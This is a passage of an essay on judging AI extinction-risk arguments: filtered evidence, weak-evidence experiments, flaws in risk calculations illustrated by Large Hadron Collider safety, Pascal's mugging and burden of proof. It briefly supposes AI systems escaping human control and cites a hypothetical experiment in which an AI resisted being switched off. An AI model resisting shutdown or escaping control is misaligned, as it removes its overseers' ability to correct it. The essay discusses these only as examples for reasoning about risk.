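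The total also depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. If every route required an AI system that had escaped human control, and the chance of such a system were 20%, the total could not exceed 20%, whether there were 44 routes or 4,000. The commenter had pointed out elsewhere that some routes need no such system, since a person might use AI to design a virus, or an arms race over AI might lead to a world war. If the routes fell into three independent groups, each requiring a condition with a 20% chance, the total could be as high as about 49%.

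Zoellner replied that he could just as easily list dozens of ways AI might prevent a mass extinction. An item on such a list lowers the total only if it blocks one of the routes or removes a danger that people would have faced anyway. An AI system that deflects an asteroid, for example, would not stop an engineered virus.

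## Correcting for how the arguments were collected

People can find weak arguments for almost any position, so Zoellner and his opponent could each offer a long list, as fringe movements also do. The length of a list is therefore poor evidence for its conclusion if its author looked only for supporting arguments. To judge such a list, a reader has to ask what its author would have written if the conclusion were false.

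### What a one-sided search does to evidence

Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* contrasts two ways of reaching a conclusion about which of two boxes, A or B, contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the outward signs and then writes down how likely box B is to contain it. A clever arguer takes money from whichever box's owner bids more, writes down that this owner's box has the diamond, and only then looks for signs that support it. The inquirer's answer is evidence about the diamond because she would have written something else if the signs had been different, while the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid him.

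The arguer may still tell the truth about each sign. If boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, and box B has one, it seems wrong to ignore the stamp. But if he has enough signs to choose from, he could make a buyer believe anything. Yudkowsky resolves this with a coin example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the site Read the Sequences. The coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two thirds of the time or one that does so a third of the time. Each head doubles the odds that it is the heads-biased coin, and each tail halves them. Somebody flips the coin ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads.

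Yudkowsky's answer is that the coin's bias could now have almost any probability, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Here are four possible rules:

| The speaker's rule | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a heads-biased coin |
|---|---|---|
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they show | 8 | 89% |
| Report any three heads, if ten flips produce that many | 1.4 | 59% |
| Report any three heads, if thirty flips produce that many | 1.0 | 50% |
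| Report every head in ten flips | 1/16 | 6% |

With thirty flips, either coin is almost certain to produce at least three heads. The listener already knew the speaker could name three, so she learns nothing about which coin he flipped when he does. An argument that an advocate was sure to find has the same ratio of 1, however good it sounds. Under the last rule, she can infer from his silence that the other seven flips were tails, which outweigh the three heads.

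The same reasoning applies to the length of a list. Suppose an advocate who searches hard finds 24 weak arguments on average if a claim is true, and 20 if it is false. If the number varies randomly around those averages, following a Poisson distribution, a list of exactly 20 has a ratio of 0.70 and slightly lowers the probability of the claim, because 20 is what the reader should expect if it is false. The list would need at least 22 arguments to support the claim, and 30 would give a ratio of 4.3. Treating each argument as separate evidence with a ratio of 1.2 would instead give a list of 20 a ratio of about 38, and would wrongly raise a prior of 1% to 28%.

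The ratio also depends on timing. It is about 1.5 when the twentieth argument arrives and the reader doesn't know whether more will follow, and it drops to 0.70 when she learns that the advocate has no more arguments.

Nobody knows the corresponding averages for AI. But capable people have spent years looking for reasons why AI might kill everyone, so we should expect a long list whether or not it will. We should also expect AI companies and their investors to offer many reasons not to worry.

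Courts deal with one-sided searches for evidence by hearing from both prosecution and defence, so that one side or the other has a motive to present any given piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but less well when a problem has many sides. The dispute over AI has many sides, because people may expect AI to stall, cause ordinary harm, enrich everyone or kill everyone. Two opposed camps may both neglect the possibility that turns out to be right.

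He also warns readers not to dismiss every argument they dislike as filtered. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to assume that a selective opponent has left out others she doesn't know, so the blue stamp is still evidence for her. The correction matters most for someone who is new to a dispute and has heard only one side.

### Whether to ignore long lists

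Zoellner draws a harsher conclusion in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*. His main example of a bad argument is *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers that Yudkowsky published in 2022, usually called the "List of Lethalities". Zoellner complains that it doesn't combine its claims into a single argument and rests on assumptions he rejects, such as that AI can be compared with human evolution and that it will improve very fast.

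He gives a more general reason for ignoring such lists. He can examine one argument on its merits, but the easiest response to a hundred is to think of a hundred for the opposite view. People tend to notice arguments that support what they already think, and he has no reason to believe that the author has weighed all the possible arguments fairly. He would rather rely on a survey of experts or a prediction market.

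He wants opponents to make their argument in a sentence or two, with every claim either obvious or backed by evidence. As an example, he thinks nuclear power costs more than solar power only because regulators require it to be as safe as possible. People who disagree can ask what share of the cost comes from regulation, or whether any country builds reactors more cheaply. Being easy to question in this way is an advantage of short arguments, but a one-sided search can produce a short argument as easily as a long one.

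Yudkowsky calls his list poorly organized and says he isn't happy with it. He explains that people arrive with different ideas about why humanity would survive, and some complain loudly if he doesn't address theirs first. A list written for such readers gets longer with every objection they raise, so its length partly reflects how many different reasons people have for optimism. A reader shouldn't count each item as another danger.

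Several people who replied to Zoellner thought he applied his standard to only one side. One of them agreed that the arguments for doom are incomplete or bad, but said the same of the arguments for survival. He compared the dispute to asking, before the combustion engine existed, whether a person could survive driving a speedboat at ninety miles an hour. The answer turned out to depend on the engineering and the pilot, and he thinks progress in the AI dispute likewise requires discussing particular systems and who will control them.

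That criticism is fair, but it doesn't support the 50% that he and another commenter took from it, because if both lists are worthless, a reader stays at her prior.

Other replies defended length. One commenter pointed out that a writer needs many more sentences to explain a subject to a stranger than to a colleague, and that many details only clarify which argument the writer is making. Another answered that leaving a premise unstated doesn't make an argument more likely to be sound. Both are right, since a reader can't count an argument's doubtful steps by counting its sentences.

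Someone else objected that overlooking even one plausible route to extinction is too dangerous. That is a good reason for engineers to check their designs for the hazards on the list, but it isn't a reason to think extinction likely. A list of everything that could go wrong on a flight would be very long, even though most flights land safely.

Zoellner is right to give the length of the list almost no weight, but he goes too far when he ignores its contents. A reader with little time can ask the list's author for his two or three strongest items, to see how good the case can get, and then check a few others at random, to see how careful he was about what he included.

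### What a weak argument reveals about stronger ones

If an advocate presents his best argument and it is weak, he has nothing better, so the argument can count against his own conclusion. *Biased information as anti-information* (Gwern, 2012) reproduces a calculation from an online chat that shows how. Suppose arguments have quality scores that average 1.05 if a claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An advocate has ten arguments and presents the four best, which score 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

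All four score above both averages, and at face value their combined likelihood ratio is 2.3 in favour of the claim. But the six he held back must each have scored below 1.07, which is more likely if the claim is false. Each unseen argument therefore has a ratio of 0.74, and the six together have a ratio of 0.17. Multiplying 2.3 by 0.17 gives 0.40, so four good arguments chosen from ten are evidence against the claim. If he had chosen the same four from only six, he would have held back two, and the overall ratio would be 1.3 in favour of the claim.

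How much his arguments prove therefore depends on how hard he searched. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) reaches a similar result for scientific experiments. In its model, weak evidence for a hypothesis can lower a perfectly rational observer's belief in it if researchers could easily have obtained stronger evidence. This can happen even if the researchers' only bias is in choosing which results to report.

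These calculations assume that the advocate knows his best arguments and uses them. Gwern raised this problem in the chat, and another participant observed that people like to begin with arguments they are emotionally attached to, which aren't always their strongest. A weak argument is therefore little evidence that good ones don't exist if it comes from a stranger online, but much better evidence if someone who has spent twenty years on the subject chose it as his best.

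How much the lack of a strong argument counts against a claim also depends on how likely it is that someone would have found one if the claim were true. Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody would have found a decisive argument by now if AI is going to kill everyone, and that nobody could find one if it isn't. The lack of such an argument would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.1, or more than three bits against the claim. If the chance were only 20%, the ratio would be 0.8, or about a third of a bit. The 20% figure seems closer for a catastrophe without precedent, since the usual kinds of proof would be missing even if it were coming. The same allowance applies to people who argue that AI is safe and can't prove it.

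### Experiments on weak evidence

People draw conclusions from what an advocate leaves out. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, study damning with faint praise. For the experiment, described in their earlier conference paper *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009), they gave 95 Cardiff University students a made-up application from James Driver, who wanted to study mathematics, and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him.

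The students then read a reference and gave a new rating. In one group, the teacher who had taught James all his advanced mathematics wrote that he was punctual and tried to look smart, and the students' ratings fell. A second group read the same praise from a tutor who met James once a term, and their ratings didn't reliably change. A third group first read the teacher's warm account of James's mathematical ability, after which their average rating was 77.5. It rose a little further when the teacher added that James was punctual.

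Bayes' rule explains all three results if the missing information counts as evidence. Suppose the teacher would mention James's talent 90% of the time if he had any, and 10% of the time if he had none. The teacher's silence then has a ratio of 10 divided by 90, or one ninth, which easily outweighs praise for punctuality. The tutor would probably say nothing about mathematics whether or not James had talent, so the tutor's silence has a ratio close to 1. The students' estimates of such probabilities predicted their ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.43.

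Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the idea with a game in which everyone could see how strong the evidence was. Two contestants know the lengths of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches. The first wins if a judge decides that the average length is above five inches, and the second wins if the judge decides it is below. Each may show the judge one stick. If the first contestant shows the longest stick and it is only six inches, the other four are no longer than that, so the average is probably below five.

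The researchers first asked 723 people which stick they would expect a contestant to show, and then had them play the judge. About two thirds expected the strongest stick. When these people saw a weak one, their average rating of the contestant's claim fell to 34.7, below the neutral point of 50. Among the third who expected something weaker, the average was 50.1. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that weak evidence backfires because listeners think the speaker had nothing better.

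Earlier experiments suggest another cause. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman asked people how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read that a bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than people who read nothing about it, although a separate group rated the credit as evidence in favour, according to Brown University (2011).

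In two of the five experiments, people chose between a certain $10 and $30 if a prediction came true. One prediction was that the Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010, and the weak evidence was a newspaper's endorsement of a single candidate in Colorado (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). Another was that milk would spoil, and the weak evidence was that the fridge had lost power for thirty minutes. In both cases, people who saw the weak evidence were less willing to bet.

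Fernbach and his colleagues think that people who read about one cause concentrate on it and forget the others, while people who read about none think of better ones themselves. This explanation fits the fridge example, where nobody is trying to persuade anyone. If they are right, belief sometimes falls because people reason soundly about an advocate, and sometimes because they neglect other causes. A reader who feels less worried after hearing a weak story about killer robots should check which of these happened. If the storyteller was a novelist, the story is no evidence about the best argument available.

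Effects like this need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. In 2010 two political scientists reported that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, and the finding became famous. Gwern notes that a 2017 attempt to replicate one of their later studies, on flu vaccines, did not find the effect. The stick game provides some support for the weak evidence effect, because it produced the effect with new materials and a preregistered plan.

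### How people combine strong and weak arguments

Under Bayes' rule, a weak argument for a claim should raise confidence in it a little, and an irrelevant one, with a likelihood ratio of 1, should leave confidence unchanged. People often do something closer to averaging. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley described this dilution effect in 1981. They asked people to make predictions about individuals and found that adding irrelevant details to useful ones made the predictions less extreme.

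*The paradox of argument strength* tested directly whether people add or average arguments. In one experiment, people who read a single strong argument for building a railway gave it an average rating of 3.75. People who read three weak arguments gave it 2.70. Those who read all four gave it 3.47, so the weak arguments reduced support for the railway. An equally weighted average of the four would have been lower, at about 2.96. In the companion experiment, on another topic, people added the arguments together. The students who read about James also rated him slightly higher when faint praise followed a strong recommendation, so averaging is common but not universal.

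Thaler (2021) found that more experienced and cognitively sophisticated people infer less from weak signals and more from strong ones. So most people may treat weak and strong evidence too much alike.

When readers judge a case by the average strength of its arguments, an advocate with one good argument and nine weak ones may persuade more people by leaving out the weak ones. His opponent has an incentive to bring them up, and Sloman has suggested that a debater could undermine a position by drawing attention to its weakest argument. So a public debate may mislead readers about how strong either side's full case is.

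Hearing a weak argument can also prompt supporters to add their own. In 2012 Omair Akhtar, David Paunesku and Zakary Tormala showed 165 Americans either strong or weak arguments for re-electing Barack Obama. According to Scientific American's *Winning Hearts with Weak Arguments*, the weak ones included praise for his wife's clothes and for the way he looked at the camera. People who already supported Obama were more willing to campaign for him after reading the weak arguments than the strong ones, apparently because they felt they could do better. His opponents' intentions were the same either way.

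Three further studies found limits to the effect. In one, it appeared only when the researchers had told supporters that they were average debaters. In others, it appeared among people who were unsure of their opposition to an all-vegetarian school cafeteria. These people also tended to write longer messages against the plan. Jarrett (2013) stresses in *How weak arguments can make a more effective call to arms* that the researchers weren't claiming that weak arguments convert anyone.

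If the same thing happens in disputes about catastrophes, poor arguments will prompt believers to write more arguments, and the collection will grow even though nobody has learned anything new about the danger. The same could happen among people who think the danger is nonsense. Nobody tested this on AI, and only the last of the four studies measured what people did rather than what they intended to do.

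### Refusing to update on persuasive arguments

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander defends people who respond to all this by declining to be persuaded. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's argument that historians had badly misdated the ancient world and finding it convincing. Then a rebuttal convinced him, and then a reply to the rebuttal did. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, so he should ignore them and trust the historians.

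He was right in terms of likelihood ratios. If a false theory about the ancient world is as likely to convince him as a true one, then his being convinced by an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1. The ratio depends on the field, however. A false theorem is hard to defend to a mathematician, so an argument that convinces her is good evidence. A reader can find out which situation she is in by checking how often she has found a case compelling and then found the rebuttal just as compelling.

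Alexander acknowledges that a person who follows this policy and never acts on surprising arguments will miss surprising truths. He thinks that people who take arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but that they are also the ones who can notice when something everybody believes is wrong. Without such people, a society could ignore a real catastrophe until it arrived.

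The policy is also hard to apply to AI because AI researchers disagree about extinction, whereas Alexander could rely on historians who largely agreed with one another. A reader who adopts the policy has to apply it to reassuring arguments too. If she discounts the case for danger because clever people can argue for anything, but accepts a clever case for safety, she is only protecting the view she started with.

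### Conducting a fairer search

A reader who can at least partly judge the arguments can correct for most of this by collecting some of them herself. She should decide before she starts to give each side the same amount of time, say three hours. If she stops when the case looks convincing, the length of her search will depend on her conclusion. She should read each side's arguments in the words of people who believe them, starting with the ones they consider strongest.

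As she reads, she should write down every argument she finds, along with her reason for rejecting any that she rejects. Her notes might show that she kept five of twelve arguments for danger and five of six for safety. A summary that gave only the five on each side would hide that more than half of the arguments for danger had failed. It would also hide whether she had judged one side more strictly, which she can check by asking, for each rejected argument, whether she would have rejected one for the other side for the same reason.

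She should then imagine that the claim is false and ask which of the arguments she would have found anyway. People would have written stories about AI systems that design viruses whether or not such systems will ever exist, so those stories have a ratio close to 1. She can give an experiment a ratio above 1 if it could have come out the other way and the researchers would have published either result. For example, if they found that an AI system resisted being switched off, she might not have found that result if AI were easy to control. She can then group the experiment with any other arguments from the same source, since a shared source limits what they can add.

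## Allowing for the chance that the reasoning is wrong

Readers who collect the arguments fairly and add them up carefully may still make a mistake, and so may experts. This matters most when an expert gives a probability very close to 0% or 100%. If an engineer calculates that a bridge has a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing this year, anyone about to drive across should worry more about a mistake in the calculation than about the calculated risk, because engineers get far more than one calculation in a billion wrong.

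### A formula for hidden flaws

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about its probability is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it isn't, so:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The rule for multiplying along a chain then gives:

P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

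Experts who publish a risk estimate give only P(X, given A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. They can allow for errors in parts of the argument, but not for the chance that the whole argument is wrong, because that would require another argument, which might also be wrong.

Suppose experts put the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the experts' figure would make little difference. Even if they had called the catastrophe impossible, the overall risk would still be one in a million.

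Ord and his co-authors looked at retractions to see how often serious arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

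Calculations, models and background theories can be wrong. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get roughly 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy. Biologists believed for more than thirty years that humans have 48 chromosomes rather than 46.

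Allowing for a possible flaw in the reasoning makes little difference to moderate estimates. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw might change 10% to 10.001%. The correction matters when the estimate is extreme, and usually only when the stakes are also enormous, since an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and his co-authors tried the formula on the Large Hadron Collider, a ring under the French-Swiss border in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, smashes protons together. Before it started up in 2008, opponents went to court in Hawaii and at the European Court of Human Rights to stop it, according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance* of Gotterdammerung*. They feared four disasters:

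- a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand and destroy everything it reached
- strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into more of the same
- magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles that might break up protons
- microscopic black holes that would grow until they had swallowed the Earth

CERN's main answer was that collisions like the collider's already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting planets and stars for billions of years. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that the Earth has survived the equivalent of about 100,000 complete collider programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

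For black holes, the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of the collider's safety than it seems. Peskin explains in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?* that a tiny neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would shoot straight through the Earth at nearly the speed of light, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed the gap with a series of fallback arguments. Black holes this small should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed but which physicists have derived in several ways. If they didn't evaporate, they should keep the electric charge that most of them would start with. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, which has survived. If black holes were both stable and neutral,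 they would either take longer than the Sun's lifetime to do any harm or already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them. Astronomers have observed many of these stars that are more than a billion years old.

Ord and his co-authors wanted more analysis before anyone relied on CERN's safety report alone. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people, so a society willing to accept at most 1,000 expected deaths would need a risk below about 1.5 in ten million. If only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as CERN's has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet that limit. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument.

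An influential analysis for an earlier American collider used about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the analysis would be about 0.3%, far higher than the risk it reported. An actual mistake came to light five years after the collider started running, when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case had overlooked the fact that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They would therefore see a surviving Earth even in a universe where such disasters were common.

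After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, so the safety argument was flawed but its conclusion was apparently right. Retraction rates are limited as evidence in the same way, because they measure how often arguments fail, not how often the danger is real when a safety argument fails. The estimate of risk therefore depends heavily on P(X, given not A), and Ord and his co-authors admit that people have very little idea what that probability is.

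Ord's own estimate of the risk was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, according to a correction that Reason added to its article. If the chance of a serious flaw was 1 in 1,000, that range implies a 0.1% to 10% chance of disaster given a flaw. The upper end is hard to believe, because a disaster would also require the collider to make black holes, which it can't do according to ordinary general relativity. The lower end is easier to defend, and a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 still amounts to 6,500 expected deaths.

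The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, but this is hardly evidence against Ord, because even his highest estimate of the risk implied a 99.99% chance of a safe outcome.

#### What the physicists could reply

When Ord presented the argument in Oxford in July 2008, Mangano objected that he could apply a one-in-1,000 chance to everything. The physicist Sean Carroll made a similar point in *Talking About LHC Safety* (2008), suggesting that invisible aliens might be testing our commitment to science and will destroy the Earth if nobody turns the collider on.

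Ord and colleagues used the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't end the world, but there is no more reason to fear dropping it than not dropping it, so the two possibilities cancel. Similarly, the possibility of Carroll's aliens cancels against the possibility of other aliens who hate colliders. The risk from black holes doesn't cancel as neatly, because physicists had seriously proposed that the collider might make them, and nobody had proposed a way that leaving it off would destroy the planet.

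The physicists' better reply is that they had more than one argument. Suppose each of the three arguments about black holes has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano built their case this way, and Ord and his co-authors, who published later, agree that it is much stronger than any single argument.

The earlier warning about shared sources applies here too, but the dependence partly helps, because if one argument fails, the next is more likely to hold. A black hole would lose its charge by a process very similar to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about that process, black holes might not evaporate, but they probably wouldn't lose their charge either, and the argument from the Earth's survival would hold. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection also doesn't apply to the argument about dense stars,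 because people would be here to notice if the white dwarfs were missing.

The three arguments come from the same two authors, but CERN had five other physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examine both the paper and the safety report, according to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. Ord and his co-authors recommend this kind of outside checking as one remedy.

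The physicists had a good case for safety, but some of them claimed more certainty than anyone's reasoning is reliable enough to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) quotes a CERN statement that the new arguments excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes.

### Confident predictions of doom

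The formula lowers very high estimates in the same way as it raises very low ones. Suppose an argument, if sound, makes extinction by AI 99% likely. A reader's overall estimate depends on how likely she thinks the argument is to be sound, and on the risk she would assign if it weren't:

| Chance the argument is sound | Result if the risk is otherwise 1% | Result if the risk is otherwise 10% |
|---|---|---|
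| 95% | 94% | 95% |
| 80% | 79% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 11% | 19% |

The less she trusts the argument, the closer her estimate will be to the risk she would assign without it, which is usually near her prior. To keep her estimate above 90%, she has to be at least nearly 90% sure that a long argument about machines nobody has built contains no serious flaw. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error would be far too low for arguments like this, since experts who have studied the question for years still reject them.

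Even a reader who gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound ends up with a risk above 10%, so the table offers sceptics less reassurance than it may appear to.

The same correction applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups, whose median estimates were 0.12% and 20%. If the median sceptic allows a 5% chance that the other side is right, her estimate rises to 1.1%. If the median concerned participant allows a 50% chance that the sceptics are right, his falls only to 10%. Her estimate moves by 3.2 bits and his by only 1.2, even though he allows for much more doubt, because the larger probability dominates the average.

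The forecasters may already have included such doubts in their figures, and adding them again would count them twice. But in that case the sceptic must have given the 20% estimate less than a 0.6% chance of being right, which is a lot of confidence in one's own view of an unsettled question.

### Pascal's mugging

If no probability can safely be set close to zero, people who make extravagant claims gain an advantage. Suppose an unarmed stranger promises to save a million lives by magic if you give him your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, so the expected benefit is a millionth of a life, and you refuse. He raises his offer to a thousand trillion lives. If you still give him one chance in a trillion, the expected benefit is now 1,000 lives, and anyone who maximizes the expected number of lives saved has to give him the wallet.

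The stakes can grow without limit while the probability stays the same. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's wager that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to believe in God. Rounding the probability down to zero would avoid the problem, but it would also mean ignoring unlikely catastrophes such as asteroid impacts.

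One answer is to use a bounded utility function, which caps how much any outcome can count. If the cap is worth a trillion lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance is never worth more than one life, whatever the mugger promises. The drawback is that further lives hardly count near the cap, so it would make little difference whether a disaster killed a trillion people or a thousand trillion. Nobody has a principled way to choose the cap, either.

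Another answer is that the probability should fall as the claimed stakes rise. The mugger can name a large number as easily as a small one, so naming a larger one is no evidence that he can deliver. The economist Robin Hanson gave a more exact reason. If the fate of a thousand trillion people depends on one person's choice, very few people can be in that person's position, so you should start by assuming that your chance of being that person is about one in a thousand trillion. The probability then shrinks as fast as the number of lives grows, and the expected benefit never exceeds about one life.

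But this rule makes some claims almost impossible to establish. If the mugger promised to save 10¹⁰⁰ lives, you would need about 332 bits of evidence to reach even odds, so you would still be right to doubt him even after he performed repeated miracles. The rule would also greatly reduce the weight of any argument that people alive today can determine the future of trillions.

Neither answer makes much difference to someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive. The philosopher Huw Price dismisses the comparison with Pascal's mugging for that reason in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). The answers do matter when someone argues that a very small probability deserves attention by multiplying it by the number of people who might ever live.

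### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more practical defence in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In sequence thinking, a person combines a best guess about each question in a single model and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, they look at a decision from several perspectives, work out what each one implies, and limit the weight of any that isn't robust. Karnofsky calls a perspective robust, roughly, if its conclusion would probably survive more information and thought.

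His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might slightly improve the odds of colonizing space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each. She halves the vaccine charity's figure twice to be cautious. She cuts the space charity's by 95% because it is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organization, by 80% because experts prefer the other charity, and by 95% because such charities have a worse record. These cuts leave the vaccine charity with a quarter of its initial estimate and the space charity with 1/8,000. The space charity still wins if its initial estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and a guess about future galactic populations can easily produce a gap that large.

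A cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one fairly weak point in favour of the space charity. Expert opinion, organizational quality and track record all favour vaccines, so she gives to vaccines. She gives no more weight to an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another than to an argument that it is ten times as promising.

Karnofsky's main reason is that a single missing or badly estimated number can ruin a long calculation. He thinks such errors tend to make an unusual plan look better than it is, so correcting them usually brings people back towards ordinary behaviour. He also points out that good forecasters combine several models and don't let any one dominate.

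Cluster thinking protects people from Pascal's mugging, but it does so by discarding information. Karnofsky concedes that it can give "this seems the better organization" as much weight as "this goal is 200 billion times as important", which would be a terrible mistake if the 200 billion were right. His rule that stranger conclusions need more robust support also counts against warnings of an unprecedented catastrophe, because such warnings will sound strange until it is nearly too late. He therefore values sequence thinking as a way to find ideas that matter enormously, but prefers cluster thinking for deciding what to do. GiveWell was seriously considering work on global catastrophic risks when he wrote, so this preference hadn't led him to dismiss them.

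A cluster thinker assessing the risk from AI would weigh the record of past inventions, the superforecasters' doubts, the experts' greater worry and the theoretical arguments for danger, and would not let any one of them decide the matter. She might support safety research without settling on a probability of extinction.

### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do without such a probability too. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they cite the lack of past cases and theory. They also argue that even a forecaster with a good model would have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. No model can supply that figure, so the final number is always a guess.

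Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record, which often leads people to trust a forecaster's guesses, can't reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which is better. A forecaster could therefore say 1% when the truth is one in a million and go undetected for a whole career.

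This point works well against estimates of 1% or less, but not against the 10% and 20% that worried researchers give. If someone gave a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated disasters and none happened, they would look foolish, because if the forecasts were right, the chance of that was only about 0.5%. Against the higher figures, Narayanan and Kapoor have to rely on their other point, that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

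They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who already believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who already worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to guess high. They are less persuaded by the reasons forecasters might guess too low, and don't discuss them.

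Their practical worry is how a government might use the estimate. A 1% chance of killing billions of people carries such a large expected harm that it could seem to justify halting AI development, whereas a 0.01% chance might not, and nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager and conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help across the range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

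A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied to the essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Another reply, Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. That charge is unfair, since they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and object only to basing policy on these estimates.

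A reader of the essay made a better objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the risk, as the essay also claims. And if a policy has to be worth having when the risk is negligible, perhaps it should also have to be worth having when the risk is high.

A decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose that delaying a new kind of AI would lead to a million deaths through slower medical progress, but would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses if the risk is above 0.125%. Unless it has other reasons to refuse, a government that believes these figures and rejects the delay is acting as though the risk were lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a government justify its restrictions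 to the people affected is their better argument, because it doesn't depend on this arithmetic.

Their position has changed little since. In 2025 they argued that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly and that people can keep under control. They recommended resilience, meaning policies that limit the damage from many kinds of failure and help people recover. Resilience is sensible for failures that people survive. It offers much less against extinction, so a government that relies on it alone is still betting that the risk of extinction is small.

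## Deciding who must prove what, and to what standard

People who can't agree how likely a catastrophe is may still have to decide together whether to risk it. A burden of proof lets them decide even if neither side has made its case. In the dispute over AI, though, each side tends to favour a rule that would make the other side lose.

### Producing evidence and persuading

In law, the burden of production is the duty to offer evidence, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court. The two can fall on different sides in the same case. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) gives the hypothetical example of a woman who shot and killed a robber in her house. Prosecutors have proved that she shot him on purpose. She says he was threatening her with a gun, and they say he was running away. She has the burden of production for self-defence, so the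 court would have convicted her if she had offered no evidence of it. Since she did offer some, the prosecutors, who have the burden of persuasion, must convince the court that she was not defending herself. The evidence conflicts, so they fail and the court acquits her.

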